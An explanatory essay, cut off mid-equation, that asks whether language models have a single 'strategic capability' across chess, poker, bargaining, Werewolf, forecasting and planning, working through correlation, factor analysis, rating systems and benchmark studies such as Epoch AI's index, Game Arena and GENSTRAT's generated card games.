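# Whether strategic capability is a single measurable trait across games, negotiation and planning

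## What it means for strategic capability to be one trait

Researchers use the term "strategic capability" for a supposed ability of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model with this ability chooses well when the outcome depends on what others do or on how a long course of events unfolds. Researchers test for it with board and card games, simulated bargaining, party games with secret roles, forecasting questions and long planning exercises. When a model beats strong opponents at one of these, people tend to call it strategically capable without qualification, and then they expect it to do well in situations nobody has tested, such as a takeover negotiation or a price war.

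Using a model's score in one game to predict how it will act elsewhere takes two steps, from the score to a trait and from the trait to other situations, and either step could fail. A model might play excellent poker and still concede far too much in a salary negotiation, in which case its poker score was evidence about poker and little else. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects to the same shortcut in mathematics, where researchers often report a benchmark score as though it were a reasoning ability. Social scientists call such a trait a construct, meaning that they can't measure it directly, as they can height, and must infer it from a pattern of test results. Strategic capability might be one construct, several, or nothing more than general capability, which is whatever makes a model score well on most benchmarks, strategic or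 not. Telling these possibilities apart requires some statistical analysis of results across many tests.

### The tasks and what they demand

In a strategic task, the best action depends on what others will do or on how a long series of events unfolds. The usual examples differ in at least five ways.

| Task | Hidden information | Players | Interests | Talk | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | None | 2 | Opposed | None | Tens of moves |
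| Poker | Opponents' cards | 2 to about 10 | Opposed | Not needed | A few bets a hand, many hands |
| Bargaining | The other side's limits and priorities | Usually 2 | Partly shared | Central | A few rounds |
| Werewolf | Secret roles | Usually 5 or more | Shared within a team, opposed between teams | Central | Several rounds of debate and voting |
| Forecasting | Most of what will decide the event | No direct opponent | Not applicable | None | One estimate, perhaps revised |
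| Long-horizon planning | Varies | None to many | Vary | Varies | Hundreds of steps or more |

Chess players need to calculate, which means working out the consequences of moves, given the rules and a belief about the opponent. Poker players also need to calculate, but they have to account for hands they cannot see. They also need to bluff sometimes, because if they bet only on good cards, their opponents soon learn that a bet means a good hand.

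Bargaining is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. If a buyer would pay up to 100 and a seller would accept 60, any price in between is better for both than no deal, but their interests conflict over how to divide the 40. The arithmetic is easy, so doing well depends on opponent modelling (forming accurate beliefs about what the other player knows, wants and will do) and persuasion (changing what the other player believes or does by communicating). Werewolf requires the same two abilities. In this social deduction game, a few players are secretly wolves, the rest try to find them, and everyone argues and votes.

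Forecasting differs from the other tasks because the forecaster makes no moves and the forecast does not change the event. It belongs on the list because many of the events depend on what governments, firms or voters decide. Long-horizon planning may also involve no rival. It is difficult because errors compound. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a hundred steps without an error only about 37 percent of the time.

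Most pairs of tasks in the table differ in several columns at once. If skill at chess and skill at Werewolf were only weakly related, the cause could be the talk, the hidden roles, the number of players or some mixture, and the result alone would not show which.

### Correlation and rank agreement

Suppose forty language models take a chess test and a bargaining test. Chess gives a rating in points and bargaining a profit in dollars, so we put the scores on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. A standardised score of +1 is one standard deviation above average. If we multiply each model's two standardised scores and average the products over all forty models, we get the correlation, written r, which ranges from −1 to +1. Models that are above average on both tests, or below average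 on both, raise r, while models that are above average on one and below average on the other lower it.

Often researchers care only about order. Rank correlation replaces each score with its place in the ranking and correlates the places. Say five models finish first to fifth at chess, and the same five finish second, first, third, fifth and fourth at bargaining. The differences in rank are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 4. With n models and no ties, Spearman's formula is

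ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1)),

which here gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. This is rank agreement in its usual form, and it has the advantage that one freakishly strong model cannot dominate the figure. The value 0.8 looks impressive, but shuffling five names at random produces agreement at least this close about once in fifteen tries. Comparisons of a handful of models deserve that much suspicion.

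The British psychologist Charles Spearman set out much of this toolkit in two 1904 papers, which covered rank correlation, test reliability, partial correlation and the idea of a general factor (Revelle, *Charles Spearman*, 2014). He proposed the general factor to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He also worried about restriction of range, which is a problem for language models too. A correlation is calculated across a set of models, so it depends on which models are included. If researchers compare only the ten strongest systems, the real differences between them are smaller but the tests are just as noisy, so the correlation usually drops even though the models' skills haven't changed.

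### One factor behind many scores

When every test in a set correlates positively with every other, the set shows a positive manifold. The simplest explanation is a single unseen variable that raises or lowers all the scores together, and the one-factor model puts this into an equation ("model" here in the statistician's sense). Write f for a language model's standing on the unseen variable and xᵢ for its standardised score on test i. Then

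xᵢ = λᵢ f + eᵢ.

The loading of test i, λᵢ, measures how strongly scores on that test follow the factor. With standardised scores and one factor, the loading is also the correlation between the test and the factor, and its square is the share of the variance in scores that the factor accounts for. The factor therefore accounts for 81 percent of the variance on a test with a loading of 0.9, but only 36 percent on a test with a loading of 0.6. The remainder, eᵢ, covers everything specific to the test, including luck. The model's key assumption is that these remainders are uncorrelated with the factor and with one another.

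From there the correlation between two tests follows quickly. Multiply the equation for test i by the equation for test j and average over all the language models. Every product that contains a remainder averages to zero, f² averages to 1 because of the standardising, and what is left is

rᵢⱼ = λᵢ λⱼ.

So two tests correlate at the product of their loadings. The Personality Project's textbook chapter *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* includes an example with loadings falling from 0.9 to 0.4. If the first four are assigned, purely for illustration, to chess (0.9), poker (0.8), bargaining (0.7) and Werewolf (0.6), they imply the six correlations in the middle column below. The right-hand column, also hypothetical, shows correlations for a case where calculation games and talking games form separate clusters.

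| Pair | One factor | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Chess and poker | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Chess and bargaining | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Chess and Werewolf | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Poker and bargaining | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Poker and Werewolf | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Bargaining and Werewolf | 0.42 | 0.85 |

Every entry in both columns is positive, and both columns average 0.56, so the average correlation alone can't distinguish a single factor from clusters. The bottom row shows the difference. With a single factor, bargaining and Werewolf correlate less than any other pair, because each is only loosely related to the factor and the talk they share adds nothing to the correlation. With clusters, they correlate so strongly that they are almost interchangeable.

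Spearman found a way to check for the one-factor pattern without knowing any loadings. *Factor Analysis* (2010), a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, contains the derivation. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a product of two correlations, one from each pair. If one factor is at work, each product contains all four loadings exactly once, so the three products must be equal. In the middle column, 0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56 all equal about 0.302. In the right-hand column, the first product is 0.765 and the other two are 0.16.

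Checking whether a single factor explains the correlations between tests requires at least four tests. Three tests yield three correlations, and a one-factor model has three loadings to adjust, so it can usually fit them perfectly even if the tests share no common trait. Seven tests yield 21 correlations but only seven loadings, so the model could well fail to fit. A study of three games is therefore weak evidence for a common strategic trait.

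Passing the check does not prove a single cause either. In the Thomson sampling model, described in the Carnegie Mellon University notes, each test draws on a random selection from hundreds of small, independent abilities. Any two tests share some abilities by chance, so their scores correlate, and the correlations come very close to the one-factor pattern although no general ability exists. In the lecturer's simulation, with 50 test-takers, 11 tests and 500 independent abilities, the standard test for a single factor did not reject the one-factor model. In the notes' second alternative, a population made up of two distinct groups can have the same averages and correlations as one that varies smoothly along a single factor. This seems especially relevant to AI, because a pool of older, weaker models and newer, stronger ones could look like a set of models that have one trait in different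 amounts.

Many analyses of benchmark scores use principal components instead of factors, and the two are easy to confuse. A component is a weighted sum of the scores, chosen to capture as much of their variance as possible, including noise, whereas a factor is a supposed cause of whatever the scores have in common. A large first component therefore overstates how much the tests share. In the Personality Project's six-test example, the true factor accounts for 45 percent of the variance and the first component for 52 percent, and the weakest test has a loading of 0.4 on the factor but 0.5 on the component.

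Applying this to AI means treating language models as the test-takers. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) did so with 29 models and 27 benchmark tasks. Factor studies of people usually use much larger samples, so Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with Bayesian methods, which handle small samples better. Studies of strategic tasks face the same shortage of models, or a worse one, because a tournament costs more to run than a multiple-choice quiz.

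### Taking out general capability, and allowing for noise

The equation doesn't show what the factor represents. If chess, poker, bargaining and Werewolf fit one factor perfectly, the factor could be a strategic trait, or it could be the general capability that also raises scores in history and chemistry. Kearns sets out the classical answer, which is that tests of the same construct should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and should do so more strongly than they correlate with tests of something else (discriminant validity). In his example, if two mathematics benchmarks correlate with each other no more strongly than either does with a geography quiz, we have no grounds for saying that models have a specifically mathematical ability. By the same reasoning, a study can't show that the trait behind strategic games is itself strategic unless it also gives the same models tests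 of something else, such as history quizzes.

Partial correlation turns this comparison into a number. It is the correlation left between two measures after one removes from each the part that a third measure predicts. For tests a and b and a general-capability score c,

r(ab, without c) = (r_ab − r_ac r_bc) / √((1 − r_ac²)(1 − r_bc²)).

Suppose chess and bargaining scores correlate at 0.63, and general capability correlates at 0.8 with chess and 0.6 with bargaining. General capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 between chess and bargaining. Dividing the remaining 0.15 by √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.6²)), which also equals 0.48, gives a partial correlation of 0.31. Chess and bargaining would then share something that the general score misses. If general capability instead correlated at 0.9 with chess and 0.7 with bargaining, the product would be 0.63 and the partial correlation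 would be zero.

Measurement error complicates all of these figures. A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that does not come from measurement error. Twenty hands of poker rank players mostly by luck, so the ranking cannot correlate strongly with anything else. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* gives Spearman's correction, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If two games correlate at 0.55 and their reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.8, the corrected value is 0.55 / √0.56, or about 0.73. With those reliabilities, two games that measured exactly the same skill would correlate at only about 0.75, so an observed 0.55 is a good deal closer to full agreement than it looks.

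People may be tempted to use the correction to rescue weak results, and Schumacker passes on several warnings from the psychologist Paul Muchinsky. Correcting a correlation does not improve the tests, and the corrected figure is not comparable with uncorrected ones or suitable for significance tests. Sometimes it exceeds 1, which is a sign that the errors are not random. Non-random errors could easily occur with language models. If the same AI judge scores two bargaining tests and favors long answers, its mistakes will push both sets of scores in the same direction.

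Noise in the general-capability score causes a different error that is easier to overlook. It can produce a partial correlation between tasks that share nothing beyond general capability. If chess and bargaining again have loadings of 0.9 and 0.7, and general capability is all that connects them, their true partial correlation is zero. But researchers have only an index of general capability. If its reliability is 0.81, it correlates at 0.9 with general capability itself, and so at 0.81 with chess and 0.63 with bargaining. Controlling for the index then leaves a partial correlation of 0.26, which could be mistaken for a strategic trait. Any claim that games share something beyond general capability has to rule out this error, and a small leftover correlation is probably not enough to do so.

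### Ratings as test scores

For most games the score that enters these calculations is a rating, a number for playing strength estimated from wins and losses against a pool of opponents. In the Elo system, which chess federations made familiar, a player with rating R_A who meets an opponent with rating R_B has the expected score

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

The Elo system counts a win as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. A player's expected score is 0.5 against an equally rated opponent, 0.76 with a 200-point lead and 0.91 with a 400-point lead. After each game, the player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where the constant K sets how large the changes are. A favourite therefore loses more points in a defeat than they gain from a win.

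The Bradley-Terry method fits the same kind of curve to all the results at once. It gives each player a positive strength p and sets the probability that player i beats player j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Setting p = 10^(R/400), where R is the player's Elo rating, gives the Elo formula. Elo ratings are updated after each game and so depend on the order of play, whereas Bradley-Terry finds the strengths that make the whole record of results most probable. Bradley-Terry suits language models better because they do not normally improve during a tournament.

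Under either method, only differences between ratings matter, since adding 100 points to every player's rating changes no prediction. Both methods also assume that one number per player is enough, even within one game. This assumption and others behind ratings sometimes fail. A practical advantage of ratings is that they usually come with standard errors, which can be used to calculate reliability. Schumacker's formula subtracts the average squared standard error from the variance of the ratings and divides the result by that variance. If ratings in a pool have a standard deviation of 200 points and each has a standard error of 100, reliability is (40,000 − 10,000) / 40,000, or 0.75.

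### Three views as predictions

People who accept everything above can still expect different patterns of correlation between tasks. One view is that strategic tasks correlate only because all benchmarks do, so no correlation would remain after controlling for general capability. A second view is that strategic tasks also share a factor beyond general capability, which affects scores on board games, bargaining and the rest but not on history quizzes. A third view is that strategic tasks fall into groups, perhaps calculation and talk, each with its own factor.

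The table shows how the predictions differ if every test loads at 0.8 on general capability and any extra strategic factor is independent of general capability, with loadings of 0.4. Each cell gives the plain correlation, followed in brackets by the partial correlation controlling for general capability.

| View | Chess and poker | Chess and bargaining | Chess and a history quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
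| General capability only | 0.64 (0) | 0.64 (0) | 0.64 (0) |
| One strategic trait as well | 0.80 (0.44) | 0.80 (0.44) | 0.64 (0) |
| Several strategic skills | 0.80 (0.44) | 0.64 (0) | 0.64 (0) |

Every plain correlation in the table is at least 0.64. All three views predict strong positive correlations throughout, so finding them favours none of the views. The views differ in their predictions for the bracketed values, especially those in the middle column, which pairs a calculation game with a talking game. The differences are also small relative to the likely error. With thirty models, a correlation of 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.11, so distinguishing it from 0.80 takes more models, or more pairs of games, than a single tournament usually supplies.

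*GENSTRAT* (2026), a benchmark of computer-generated betting games, partly follows this logic. It ranks models on 50 such games, then compares that ranking with results on new games from the same generator, on card games without betting and on games from outside the betting generator. It also includes a general-capability leaderboard for comparison. To support the idea of a single strategic trait, the rankings would need to keep agreeing as the games become less alike, and to agree more than the leaderboard predicts.

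Someone who believes in several skills must also say which tasks group together before looking at the scores. Kearns distinguishes exploratory factor analysis, which leaves every loading free and derives the groups from the data, from confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher decides beforehand which loadings must be zero. With six or eight tasks and a few dozen models, exploratory analysis will produce some grouping, and a plausible explanation for it is seldom hard to find.

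The views differ on whether a chess score improves a forecast of bargaining skill that already uses a good index of general capability. If general capability is all there is, the chess score is redundant. If there is also a single strategic trait, the chess score improves the forecast. If games, negotiation and planning draw on separate skills, the chess score helps predict poker but not bargaining. Mixtures are also possible. Revelle notes that in research on human abilities, narrower group factors can themselves correlate and so give rise to a broader factor above them. If the correlations that remained after accounting for general capability were 0.44 within groups and 0.15 between them, the second and third views would each be partly right, and the open question would be whether 0.15 is large enough to rely on in a forecast.

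## The view that strategic skill is general capability

A model that writes good code usually answers hard science questions well too. People who think strategic skill is simply general capability expect such a model to also do well at chess, bargaining and planning. They attribute any differences in play between equally capable models to luck and the quirks of each game.

A single factor accounts for most of the differences between models on ordinary benchmarks, and proponents of this view presume that strategic tasks follow that factor too. Playing a game from a written description takes reading, keeping track of a changing situation and reasoning about consequences, and coding and mathematics take much the same skills. On this view, anyone who wants to add a separate strategic trait would have to show that it predicts something the general factor doesn't. A lot of data supports the general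 factor on ordinary benchmarks, but there is much less evidence that it extends to strategic tasks, because very few of the test batteries used to find it contain one.

### The factor in ordinary benchmarks

One early study seems to count against the view. Burnell and colleagues analysed the results of 29 language models from 2020 to 2023 on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language-model tests. Most of the correlations between tasks were positive, with an average of 0.56. But a procedure that weighs a factor model's fit against its simplicity favoured three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The three factors accounted for 82 percent of the variance, and a separate Bayesian analysis grouped the tasks in much the same way.

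A defender of one general factor can reply that the three factors were not independent. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, so a broader factor could lie behind them. The three-factor model also fit poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, when researchers usually want at least 0.95. And the language-modelling factor may reflect the mix of models tested at the time. Some were raw text predictors, while others had been trained to follow instructions, and the trained ones tended to do worse on language modelling (r = −0.50) and better on reasoning (r = 0.44). Today's chatbots have all had such training, and later studies rarely test next-word prediction, so that split probably matters less now, though the one between comprehension and reasoning is harder to dismiss.

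The general factor looks stronger in a study of far more models. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 entries on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They chose 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, averaging 0.73.

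Ilić and Gignac had planned to model those correlations with four ability groups beneath a general factor, but the fitted model contained negative variances, which are impossible. Models with one or two factors fitted badly. They settled on a bifactor model, in which every test loads on a general factor and some tests also load on a narrower factor independent of it. The narrower factor covered reading and knowledge. They also allowed three pairs of very similar tests to share variance that neither factor explained. In this model, the general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance. Its loadings ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, and a mathematics test had the highest.

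Nine of the 12 scores came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, and the three knowledge scores correlated with each other at 0.98 or more, which makes them practically one test. Ilić and Gignac concede that such a narrow range may have inflated the general factor. Even after accounting for that factor, the reading and knowledge tests had an average loading of 0.50 on a narrower factor of their own. A strategic factor could likewise exist alongside a general factor as strong as the one they found.

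More recent data also support this view. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, collected by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It used parallel analysis to choose the number of factors, keeping a factor only if it was larger than random data of the same shape would produce. Only one factor met this criterion, and it accounted for 75 percent of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it, so even the two benchmarks with the lowest loadings should correlate at about 0.58 or higher.

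This is the cleanest one-factor result of the three, though parallel analysis also pointed to a single factor in Ilić and Gignac's data, where a one-factor model fit badly. Haznitrama and colleagues read the result as a criticism of benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. They built three new tests from tools that neuropsychologists use on patients and gave the tests to ten models. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, which supports the general-capability view. One of the tests, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated with that average at only 0.09. Models still read images unreliably, and ten models give only a rough estimate, but it seems that a test can look like a reasoning test and still fall largely outside the factor.

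### One number per model

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, takes the general factor seriously enough to give each model a single score. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes that every model has a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Elo formula, with the benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope determines how fast scores rise as models improve. Since many models have taken several of the tests, Epoch AI can estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and compare models that never took the same test. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has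 150.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written when the index covered 39 benchmarks, reports that one number per model predicts the actual scores very well. It would predict them badly if the benchmarks had little to do with one another.

The correlations between individual benchmarks are also high. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73, but its summary and method note describe the calculation inconsistently. The summary lists 17 benchmarks and the method note 15. The summary gives a median of 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category, while the method note reverses these figures. The summary is probably right, since it also describes correlations across categories as nearly as high as those within them. If so, model rankings on a mathematics test and a coding test are almost as similar as rankings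 on two mathematics tests. The categories are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", with none for strategy.

Some pairs of benchmarks shared as few as five models, which is very few for a rank correlation. Epoch AI also warns that the age range of the models affects the result. One of its data sets runs from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test will put models that far apart in the same order. Rankings can differ more when the tests include only models from the past year or so.

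To see what remains after removing the common dimension, Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Many scores were missing, so Epoch AI estimated each one from the five nearest neighbours in the data. This probably strengthens the common pattern a little, because it assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks have similar scores on others. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, and all its weights were positive.

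Half is well below 75 percent, even though a component includes noise that a factor leaves out. The methods differ too much for a strict comparison, but one likely reason for the gap is that the lower figure came from a wider range of tests, including video, computer use and games. General factors tend to look largest when the tests are similar, so adding strategic tasks to the ten benchmarks of Haznitrama and colleagues might lower the 75 percent. That drop alone would not show that the strategic tasks had a factor of their own.

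The second component only just exceeded what random data would give. It had positive weights on tests of office work and computer use and negative weights on video understanding and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as "Claude". The five models with the highest values on it were all Claude models from the developer Anthropic, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". What benchmarks measure besides general capability seems, in this case, to depend partly on who built the model. (Whether the general component is itself a real ability or a by-product of developers improving everything at once is a further question, which Epoch AI leaves open.)

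### Where games fall

The 27 tasks in the study by Burnell and colleagues and the 12 in Ilić and Gignac's include no games, negotiations or long planning exercises. The ECI's formula requires scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks that report Elo-style ratings. This excludes the most obvious strategic tests, such as chess and poker ratings. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but none for strategic tasks.

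The component analysis did include a few games. BALROG, a benchmark built from computer games such as the dungeon adventure NetHack, has a weight of 0.27 on the general component. LiveBench, a broad mixture of questions, has the same weight, and GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, is slightly higher at 0.30. Judging by this one benchmark, playing games is about as good a sign of general capability as answering exam questions.

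The Factorio Learning Environment, where models plan and build automated factories, is not among the twelve benchmarks that make up most of the general component, and it has a weight of 0.33 on Claudiness. It and BALROG both require planning over many steps, but only BALROG clearly follows the general component. Neither has a human or AI opponent whose beliefs the model must work out, so their results provide little evidence about skill at poker or bargaining.

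*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) tests models on six video games and compares eight models' results with their results on 20 ordinary benchmarks. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can ruin a level with one wrong push. The game's ranking of the models agreed most closely with rankings in mathematics and coding. In Ace Attorney, a courtroom drama, the player looks for contradictions in testimony, and the ranking agreed with a language benchmark. The rankings in Tetris and the number puzzle 2048 agreed with tests of pattern recognition.

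The researchers then applied low-rank factorisation to the table of scores. This approximates each model's score on a benchmark as a sum over a few hidden features, multiplying how much of each feature the model has by how much the benchmark requires. They describe four features, roughly language and knowledge, coding, puzzle-solving, and physical reasoning. Sokoban drew on puzzle-solving and physical reasoning, and Ace Attorney mainly on language. However, a table of scores can be split into features in many equally good ways, and four features are a lot for eight models.

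They also tried to predict each game's ranking from scores in five subjects. The table shows each subject's weight and, in the last column, the correlation between predicted and actual results.

| Game | Language | Physics | Visual | Mathematics | Coding | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.41 | 1.01 | 0.81 | 2.16 | 2.21 | 0.93 |
| Tetris | 1.76 | 0.00 | 1.36 | 1.98 | 2.22 | 0.83 |
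| Ace Attorney | 3.39 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 2.43 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Candy Crush | 0.68 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 2.46 | 0.86 |
| 2048 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.88 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Super Mario Bros | 0.28 | 1.91 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The high correlations are less impressive than they look, because five weights and a constant can be adjusted to fit almost any ranking of eight models. *LMGAME-BENCH* treats Ace Attorney as the language game, but gives mathematics a higher weight for it than for Sokoban. The two games are also more closely related than the factorisation suggests. When the models use software that describes the screen to them, their published scores in the two games have a rank correlation of 0.74, almost exactly Epoch AI's median for ordinary benchmarks. With only eight models, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.95. Still, these figures are consistent with the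 view that scores in both games mostly follow general capability and differ in the details.

Nearly all the games are single-player puzzles, so evidence about strategy against opponents has to come from elsewhere. Ace Attorney has characters who lie, but they follow a script and don't adapt to the player.

### Games against opponents

A larger data set comes from Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 147,015 matches between 39 models in ten games, including chess, poker and bargaining. It combines the results into one Bradley-Terry rating per model, weighting every game equally. Such a rating can be calculated even if the games have nothing in common, and the paper lists the assumption of a single underlying strength among its limitations.

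The separate ratings for each game are more useful here. Calculated from the published ratings, Spearman's rank correlation is 0.66 between chess and checkers, and about 0.76 between each of them and dots and boxes, a pencil-and-paper game of claiming squares on a grid. The three correlations average 0.73, the same as Epoch AI's median.

If strategic games shared a trait of their own, we would expect scores on two games of pure calculation to correlate more strongly than scores on a coding test and a science test. These three games don't show that pattern, which is roughly what the general-capability view predicts. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the Game Arena pool consists of fairly recent models. One of the oldest is o3, from April 2025. Epoch AI's benchmarks often span several more years of progress, which raises their correlations. In a pool as wide as Epoch AI's, the correlation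 between the board games might well be higher than 0.73.

The differences between models' chess and checkers rankings are also too systematic to be noise. Ratings in the chess pool have a standard deviation of about 400 points and a typical standard error of about 20, so their reliability is above 0.99. The differences also depend on the developer. All eight of Google's Gemini models and all five of xAI's Grok models rank at least as high in chess as in checkers. The reverse is true of all twelve Claude models, and the gap can be large. Claude Opus 5 ranks 26th in chess and 6th in checkers. This pattern looks a lot like Claudiness, but within two board games. It is hard to explain on the general-capability view, which can attribute such gaps only to luck and the quirks of each game, but a single strategic trait would not explain them either.

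None of these figures includes a measure of general capability for the same models. *GENSTRAT* does include one, the public leaderboard LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Over eleven models, LMArena's ranking agreed at 0.75 with the ranking from GENSTRAT's betting games, so a model's popularity as a chatbot is a fairly good predictor of how well it bets. But in almost every set of games the researchers held back for testing, results agreed with the GENSTRAT ranking more closely than LMArena did. This could be a sign of something strategic beyond general capability, or LMArena may just be a noisy index of general capability, since voters may reward style as well as substance.

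*SocialGym* (2026) contains an apparent counterexample to this view, but the evidence is weak because most of the models scored so closely. In its tournament of social games among ten models, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, came second in the two economic games, one of which was bargaining. Size is a rough guide to general capability, so on this view it should have finished near the bottom. But those games clearly separated only the winner, GPT-5-mini, from the rest. The other nine models were within 64 Elo points of one another, so the best of them would be expected to score only about 59 percent against the worst. A test that barely separates models can't show much correlation with general capability, even if the skill it tests is closely related to general capability.

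### What a battery without strategic tests can show

A battery of science, coding and reading tests can't reveal a strategic trait that is independent of general capability, because none of the tests would load on it. The trait would contribute nothing to the correlations between tests, so the analysis would find only the general factor, whether or not the trait existed. This would be true with 156 models as well as 29, and even if the general factor accounted for 95 percent of the variance instead of 75. The large general factors in these studies make it reasonable to expect strategic tasks to follow general capability to a considerable degree, but they don't show whether those tasks share anything more.

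Adding a single game isn't enough to detect a separate strategic trait. If BALROG were the only test that drew on such a trait, researchers couldn't distinguish the trait from whatever else is peculiar to BALROG. They would need to give the same models at least two strategic tests alongside the ordinary ones, then check whether the strategic scores correlate more than general capability predicts. Telling one strategic trait from two would take several more tests. Game Arena has the games and Epoch AI has the ordinary benchmarks. Both concentrate on leading models, so they probably cover many of the same ones. A researcher could match up the results and check whether chess, poker and bargaining scores still correlate after controlling for the ECI.

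## The view that strategic skill is a trait of its own

People who hold this view accept that capable models tend to play well, but they argue that some models are better at games than their other abilities suggest, and keep this advantage from one game to the next. If the advantage carries over to games nobody has played before, it can't come from memorised chess openings or poker strategy.

The case rests mostly on *GENSTRAT*, which Vartan Shadarevian and colleagues at Princeton University and Google released in May 2026 and have since revised. The May version covered nine models and stressed that models of nearly equal overall strength do well in different kinds of games. The revision adds three models from September 2026 and several sets of new games, and it argues for a general strategic ability, at least within its own family of games.

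### Games that no model has seen

When a test uses a fixed set of famous games, models may have read about them in training, and good results may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. Shadarevian and colleagues therefore wrote a program that invents card games. Each has two players, hidden cards and chips to win, and one player's gain is always the other's loss. The program chooses the deck, the hand sizes, the scoring and the order of the phases, which can include betting, auctions, simultaneous choices and peeks at hidden cards. An earlier benchmark of invented games, *Measuring General Intelligence* (2025), had a language model write them, but this lets the model's habits influence the kinds of games produced.

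Many random designs make bad games, so the researchers had random players play each candidate 2,000 times. They rejected games that ran too long, contained phases almost nobody reached or gave one seat more than 65 percent of the wins. Of the 12,351 candidates, 2,000 passed, and the researchers picked 50 that differed from one another as much as possible.

In game 4643, Alice and Bob each start with ten chips, put three in the pot and get three cards from a deck of eight (the ten, jack, queen and king of clubs and hearts). Some hands give a player a secret position. For example, if Alice has three clubs, she becomes Sentinel and sees one of Bob's cards. In the first betting round, players can stake as many chips as they like. Each may then peek at one of the opponent's cards, which costs a chip half the time. Finally, both draw another card and bet again, one chip at a time. The higher total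 wins, but each king subtracts three points and a pair of jacks adds three.

Poker habits don't help much here. A king is worth 13 minus 3, which is no more than a ten. The draw before the second bet empties the deck, so each player then holds four of the eight cards and can work out the other's hand by elimination. Peeking just before that draw is useless, because the player risks a chip for information they are about to get anyway.

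Shadarevian and colleagues describe how the games differ by scoring each one on five axes, using simulations of simple players, not language models. The last column shows how the gap in strength between the six best and three weakest models changes from the lowest-scoring third of the games to the highest.

| Axis | What it measures | Gap between strong and weak models |
|---|---|---|
| State space | How many distinct situations random players reach (on a logarithmic scale) | Grows by 1.7 chips |
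| Temporal contingency | How far the comparison between actions depends on hidden cards and later play | Grows by 1.9 chips |
| Information | How much a player loses by ignoring their own cards | Grows less |
| Opponent dependence | How far the comparison between actions changes with the opponent's strategy | Shrinks |
| Precision | How much better the best action is than its neighbours | Shrinks |

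Temporal contingency matters most in the results, so its definition is worth spelling out. At a given decision, let Q(a, c) be the chip lead a player can expect after action a in circumstances c, which cover the unseen cards, the opponent's strategy and the player's own later moves. The variance of Q over all actions and circumstances has three parts:

V_total = V_a + V_c + V_a×c.

V_a reflects actions that are better on average, V_c reflects luck that helps or hurts every action equally, and V_a×c reflects cases where the better action depends on the circumstances. The score is V_a×c / V_total, averaged over decisions. The axis doesn't isolate planning, despite its name. Calling a hidden coin toss would get the maximum score of 1, although it takes one move and no foresight. The researchers give a similar example.

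Strong models outperform weaker ones most in large games where the best move depends on hidden information or later events. Their lead is smaller in games where the opponent's strategy matters most. This counts somewhat against a separate strategic trait, since dealing with other players is much of what distinguishes strategy from ordinary reasoning. But the smaller lead may partly be due to the size of the games, because those where the opponent's strategy matters most tend to be small, and all models play more alike in small games.

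### The tournament and its ratings

Before each game, a model receives a rulebook of 8,600 to 39,000 characters. At every turn it gets a description of what it can see and a list of legal actions. Twelve models played 40,412 matches. They played each shuffled deck twice, swapping seats the second time, so that a lucky deal helped each side once.

Instead of counting wins, as Bradley-Terry ratings do, the researchers used the size of each win. Write y for the chip lead of the first player over the second at the end of a match. In game 4643, if Alice bets at once and Bob folds, she is three chips up and he is three down, so y is 6. The model for a match between players i and j is

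y = αᵢ − αⱼ + ε,

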